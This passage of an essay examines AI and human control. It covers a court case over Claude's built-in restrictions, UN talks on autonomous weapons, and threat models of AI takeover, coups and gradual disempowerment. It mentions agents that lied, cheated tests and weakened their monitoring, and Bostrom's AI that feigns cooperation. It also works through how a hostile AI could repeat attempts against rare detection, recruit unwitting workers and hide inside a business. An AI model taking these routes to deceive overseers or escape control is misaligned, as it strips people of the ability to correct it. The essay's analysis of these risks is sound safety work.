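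On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It added that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major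 cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

Both sides appeal to effectiveness. The Pentagon wants a tool that is available whenever a commander needs it, and Anthropic doubts that the tool is good enough to kill without supervision. They could both be right. They also draw opposite conclusions from the models' unreliability. Anthropic cites it as a reason to keep people in control of lethal decisions. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and she and another judge suggested that such unpredictability could justify treating it as a risk. But a competitor's model would be just as opaque, so replacing Anthropic would change who has a say over how the military uses AI but wouldn't make a weapon any easier to predict.

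Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons work or who should be accountable for them. Even if Anthropic wins, its contract would not let anyone stop a particular strike.

### New rules for autonomous weapons

Governments have also been trying to agree on what to permit. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a Geneva conference that ended on 21 November. The 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft international rules on lethal autonomous weapons, but postponed deciding whether the rules will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors could block it.

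The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that any rules must respect states' defence interests. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents who weakened the agreement.

Russia is partly right, because the laws of war already require attackers to verify targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but thinks it leaves too many questions unanswered. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people directly. Countries could still use other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of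 their use.

These proposals don't require a person at the controls of every weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself could remain legal, since its crew decides in advance where and when it may fire. For attacks on people, the ban would in practice require a human to choose the target. The ICRC wants the ban partly because it expects these weapons to harm more civilians. Its other reason concerns what people are owed, and would still apply if the weapons became more accurate. In August its president and the UN secretary-general called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

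Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the experts' existing draft has two weaknesses. It covers human control before and during an attack, but once jamming cuts a drone's link, only the instructions given before launch still apply. It also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems, although they may know more about how a weapon fails than the officer who launches it.

The ICRC is hopeful because governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before their use became widespread. But no army depended on those lasers at the time, whereas Ukraine already uses self-guiding Hornet drones in large numbers.

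## Could an AI acting against people manage without them?

Hardly anyone would knowingly supervise an AI that was trying to take power from humanity. If even a highly intelligent AI needs supervisors to be effective, one acting against people would blunder without them, and people could probably stop it. Otherwise, human safety depends on other things, such as the AI's aims, its lack of robots and people's ability to fight back.

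### The argument in five premises

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Katja Grace sets out and criticises a version of the threat argument in which AI systems with bad aims could take control either rapidly, through extraordinary abilities, or gradually, by accumulating power and resources. The table splits a simplified version of the argument into five premises.

| Premise | Main evidence |
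|---|---|
| Companies build AI agents that plan, invent and persuade much better than people do | AI beats people at chess, hard diagnoses and some mathematics, but agents still run shops badly |
| At least one of these agents has aims that conflict with people's interests | Agents have lied for profit, cheated on tests and weakened their own monitoring, though nobody knows how often |
| The agent can carry out a long operation with nobody supervising it | Agents can do this well when a computer checks the results, but much less well when nothing does |
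| The agent can get the labour, machines and money it needs | AI still depends on people for all three |
| People, who have AI systems of their own, don't stop it in time | Hurried supervisors often miss a machine's mistakes, but people who check the original sources catch some |

The premises aren't independent, because an agent that plans and persuades very well will also find it easier to hire workers and avoid discovery. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance should therefore give the whole argument more than the 33 percent they would get by treating the premises as independent.

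People who think effective operations need human supervisors reject only the premise that an AI could work unsupervised. They have a point about current agents. Taking power is more like running a business than proving a theorem, because the results come late, other people interfere and no program can check the plan in advance. This difficulty protects people only until agents get better at such work, and they have been improving quickly.

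Even an unreliable agent could be dangerous if it can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of getting the agent caught and shut down for good, and the agent tries again after any other result. It will eventually succeed about 5 percent of the time. If people catch only one attempt in 1,000, an equally skilled agent will succeed about 91 percent of the time. People can't count on early detection. The Australian government, for example, heard about the breach of its Medicare portal three months late.

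### Workers instead of supervisors

An AI acting against people would need them for only some of the jobs they do around autonomous systems. It would already have a goal, and anyone who could stop it or hold someone accountable for it would be an obstacle. But it would still need people to do physical work and to supply information it couldn't get for itself.

An AI could depend on human workers and still have power over them, just as medieval kings ruled the peasants who grew their food. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. If the systems killed everyone before they could do those tasks themselves, they would soon stop running. Dependence on human labour therefore protects people better against extinction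 than against losing power, and it protects them against extinction only if the AI acts to keep itself running and correctly judges what that requires.

At present AI systems depend on a great many people:

| What AI needs | Who supplies it | Why they supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Crews at power stations and on the grid | Wages |
| Chips | Miners, chip-factory staff and shippers in many countries | Wages |
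| Repairs | Technicians in data centres | Wages |
| Money | Investors and customers | Profit, or because the AI is useful to them |
| Legal standing | A company or person who signs contracts and holds the bank account | Profit |

Most of these people could help a hostile AI without sympathising with it. An electrician at a data centre usually can't tell what the chips are computing, and is paid the same regardless. In San Francisco, an AI agent has already hired people to work in a shop.

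Some people might help such an AI willingly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman AI would find ways to act in the physical world. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, suggests that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just by asking them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. Their reaction shows that some people become attached to a model, though not that they would help it against other people.

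Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI acting against people to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Those bosses had spent years building an organisation, and their associates knew that informers were punished. An AI that had just stopped obeying its owner would have no reputation for punishing informers. Its accomplices couldn't sue if it failed to pay them, and a bank could freeze its money.

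A plan with many accomplices is also hard to keep secret. If each person who knows the plan has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, it stays secret 37 percent of the time with 100 accomplices and less than 0.01 percent of the time with 1,000. People who don't know whom they are working for can't expose the plan, so a hostile AI would be safest inside an ordinary business. It would lose much of their help once they found out what it was doing, though by then it might no longer need them.

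### How soon could robots do the work?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself going if every human died. It would have to run the power stations, mine the raw materials, make new chips and repair everything that broke. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years.

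Today's humanoid robots are far from good enough to replace people. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the latest model from UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. MERICS's *UBTech* describes the company's work with large technology firms as limited to pilots and proof-of-concept tests. At a factory in South Carolina, a robot called Digit carries 25-pound baskets of parts from a press to a washing machine for eight hours a day. According to IIoT World, it works inside a plastic cage for safety and costs $10 to $25 an hour, compared with about $20 for a new employee.

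TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a forecast of nearly 60,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2026 and perhaps 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of about 70 percent a year. If growth continued at that rate and every robot lasted, the world would have 20 million humanoids in 2036, close to the end of Cotra's ten years. She guesses that AI systems currently depend on tens of millions of people.

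Lee mainly objects to the assumptions behind a calculation like this. Robots wear out, and one that needs a new elbow motor every week can't replace a worker. If each robot lasted only a week, keeping 20 million in use would take more than a billion new ones a year. At the same growth rate, production wouldn't reach that level until 2045. Growth may also slow. Six years ago Lee watched sidewalk robots deliver lunch at a university and expected to see them everywhere soon. The robots worked, and the company behind them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere.

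He also expects the last few percent of the work to be the hardest to automate. A cheap specialised machine may do 99 percent of a job but need a person on site for the rest, for example in a Chilean mine or up a telephone pole. Some knowledge exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could work out much of the rest by trial and error.

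Scientific American cites "lights-out" factories, which run without workers on the floor, as a sign that AI systems could build and repair complicated objects. Machines in these factories can handle a well-defined production line, but people still deliver materials and fix unusual breakdowns, so the factories aren't evidence that machines can keep the whole supply chain going.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that it could also operate robots, because doing every remote job already takes real-time control and spatial reasoning. Using official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, because it could build its own workers. Getting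 there would be slower, since electricity generation would take about four years to double.

Binder says a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that worked eight hours a day, as Digit does, and was half as productive as a person would take 250 days, not counting repairs. That would still be a good investment, so companies have a strong reason to build robots as soon as they work well. A hostile AI might therefore never have to build a robot workforce in secret, because its owners would be building one openly for profit.

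The AI might not need robots for everything, either. Lee and Cotra discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but he expects it would take tens of millions of workers and doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands, at which point a few defectors or coerced workers might be enough. She wants someone to track how many people AI depends on as the number falls, which would be more useful than another forecast of when it reaches zero.

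### Would a superior intelligence find a way?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently intelligent AI could overcome its lack of a body. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, lists six abilities that might help it take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An AI that excelled at one might use it to acquire the others. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that comes to contribute more to its own improvement than they do. It then pretends to cooperate while preparing in secret, and acts openly once nobody can stop it.

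Bostrom calls an AI's ability in an area such as strategy a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. An AI that was a better strategist than everyone else combined would be hard to beat, so the definition already assumes much of the AI's advantage. It is harder to say whether one AI could get that far ahead, because its rivals would be people with advanced tools of their own, as Grace argues about agents in general.

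The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a big gain in intelligence need not bring a big gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans the dominant species. Davis answered that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligent computer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, rather than as a human is to a mouse.

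François Chollet's point that people rely on shared knowledge and tools supports Davis's case against a lone genius, but it applies less to AI, because language models have already learned from much of what people have written and a company can make thousands of copies of a model in a day.

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI, argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. They might not act together, because copies working for rival companies might have conflicting instructions, and some could report the others. People could also switch off the computers the copies run on, at least at first.

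Lee bases his main proposal, which he calls "physicalism", on that physical dependence. He writes in Understanding AI that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He therefore proposes keeping people firmly in control of the physical world and protecting power plants and factories from hacking. This would help even if nobody learned how to give AI good aims. But people can cut the power only if they realise that something is wrong and agree to act. The more hospitals, banks and water companies depend on an AI, the more harm switching it off would do, so officials will want to be surer that a shutdown is necessary before they order one.

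### Soldiers who can refuse

A small group of people could also use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of elite units, including the KGB's Alpha Group, declined to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days.

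Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove this restraint. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve one person, and those models might later run much of the government. Or a few people could keep for themselves AI systems that are far better at planning and hacking than anyone else's.

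In all these cases, the danger comes from the humans at the controls. Having a human in the loop doesn't help if that person is the one giving the illegal orders. Protection used to come from the large number of people who had to go along with such orders, most of whom had no supervisory role.

Soldiers' refusal to follow orders has never been a reliable protection. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the crackdown. Still, a leader who can't be sure who will refuse has to be more careful than one whose army is fully automated.

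Robot armies don't exist yet, and drones need people to load and repair them, but a coup needs far fewer machines than an economy does. Coup leaders may have to hold only a few buildings for a few days, after which many officials will obey whoever seems to have won. A bigger obstacle is that governments, courts and opposition parties could have capable AI too, depending on how widely companies share their best models. Wide sharing makes a coup harder but also gives more people access to dangerous abilities.

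AI systems could also refuse orders, as soldiers do. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models not to help with coups, and outside auditors to check them for secret loyalties. Such training could work better than human conscience, because every copy of a model would share it. But it could also fail in every copy at once if plotters retrained the model, which the Soviet plotters could not do with the Alpha Group.

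Military buyers may not want a model that refuses unlawful orders, and the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's built-in restrictions against Anthropic. Such a model will sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake. An officer can usually give that order to somebody else, but a coup may be impossible to reverse.

A coup leader who replaced human officials with AI systems would also make himself vulnerable, because he would have to trust those systems with the police and the army and would have few people left to check on them. If the systems had aims of their own, he would already have given them much of the control they needed to pursue those aims.

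### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, people could still vote and buy things, but institutions would have less reason to do what they wanted.

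Their closest comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. These governments can buy the support of the army and the elite and ignore most other people. Binder makes the same comparison and warns that full automation could turn every state into a petrostate. If a government got 60 percent of its revenue from wage taxes, a month-long general strike would cost it 5 percent of a year's revenue, before counting lost production. If wage taxes supplied only 6 percent, the same strike would cost it half a percent, and AI would keep the factories running.

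At first this might not look like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people growing richer while making a smaller share of economic decisions, with crime falling and government services improving. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy. No AI would have to be hostile for this to happen, because each company and government would have its own reasons to hand over more decisions. Making each AI do what its owner wants therefore wouldn't solve the problem. A House of Lords Library briefing that draws on the 2025 International AI Safety Report describes a similar "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI properly.

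Kulveit and colleagues dispute the usual reply that people would notice and stop it. They argue that losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. Voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, for example, but the companies replacing them would have more money each year to spend on lobbying and advertising.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this still gives people too small a role. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. They show a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. People also act on what they expect. Customers who think a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing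 their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise long before it does.

He argues convincingly that disempowerment is not inevitable, but he also expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI, and people can lose such conflicts. Strikes and tax revolts work best while companies and governments still need people, so workers who wait until the harm is obvious may have little bargaining power left.

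Norway is a counterexample among oil states. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, run its ministries and serve in its army. No country has yet tested whether democracy would survive if the government needed its citizens for none of these things.

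### Paying for control

Human control can be worth keeping even if it makes nearly every operation slower and more expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that human control reduces the output of a society's AI systems by 5 percent and lowers the annual chance of permanently losing control from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. With a constant annual chance p, a society keeps control for 1/p years on average. It would therefore average 500 years of full output without human control and 1,000 years at 95 percent with it, equivalent to 950 years of full output.

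A company that looks only ten years ahead would reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It would expect to lose about 1 percent of its output over that time at the higher risk and about 0.5 percent at the lower one, so it wouldn't pay 5 percent to reduce the risk. Society therefore can't count on companies to keep humans in control out of self-interest. The calculation also assumes that the control works, but a supervisor who approves everything costs money without reducing the risk.

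Some forms of control may not hold back production much. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. A country could therefore reserve a few essential jobs, such as operating power stations, for people. People would then keep some of the leverage that workers and soldiers have now, provided they knew when to use it. But Binder expects competition to move production to wherever the rules are loosest, which would make this hard to sustain.

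An international agreement could reduce that pressure. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a proposal that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

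- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- governments and the public hear about risks and incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham's case doesn't depend on human control making AI more effective. Under the proposal, people could notice a problem and step in without having to approve every action, which is closer to a human on the loop. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, which partly answers who should have control. But an elected leader could attempt a coup, and the published guardrails don't specify who would stop a government that misused its own AI.

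The word "always" may be the hardest part of the principle to follow. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham from the government's AI Security Institute, which said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. If the institute is right, governments that took the principle literally would have to keep some systems away from important work, or not build them, until someone found better methods.
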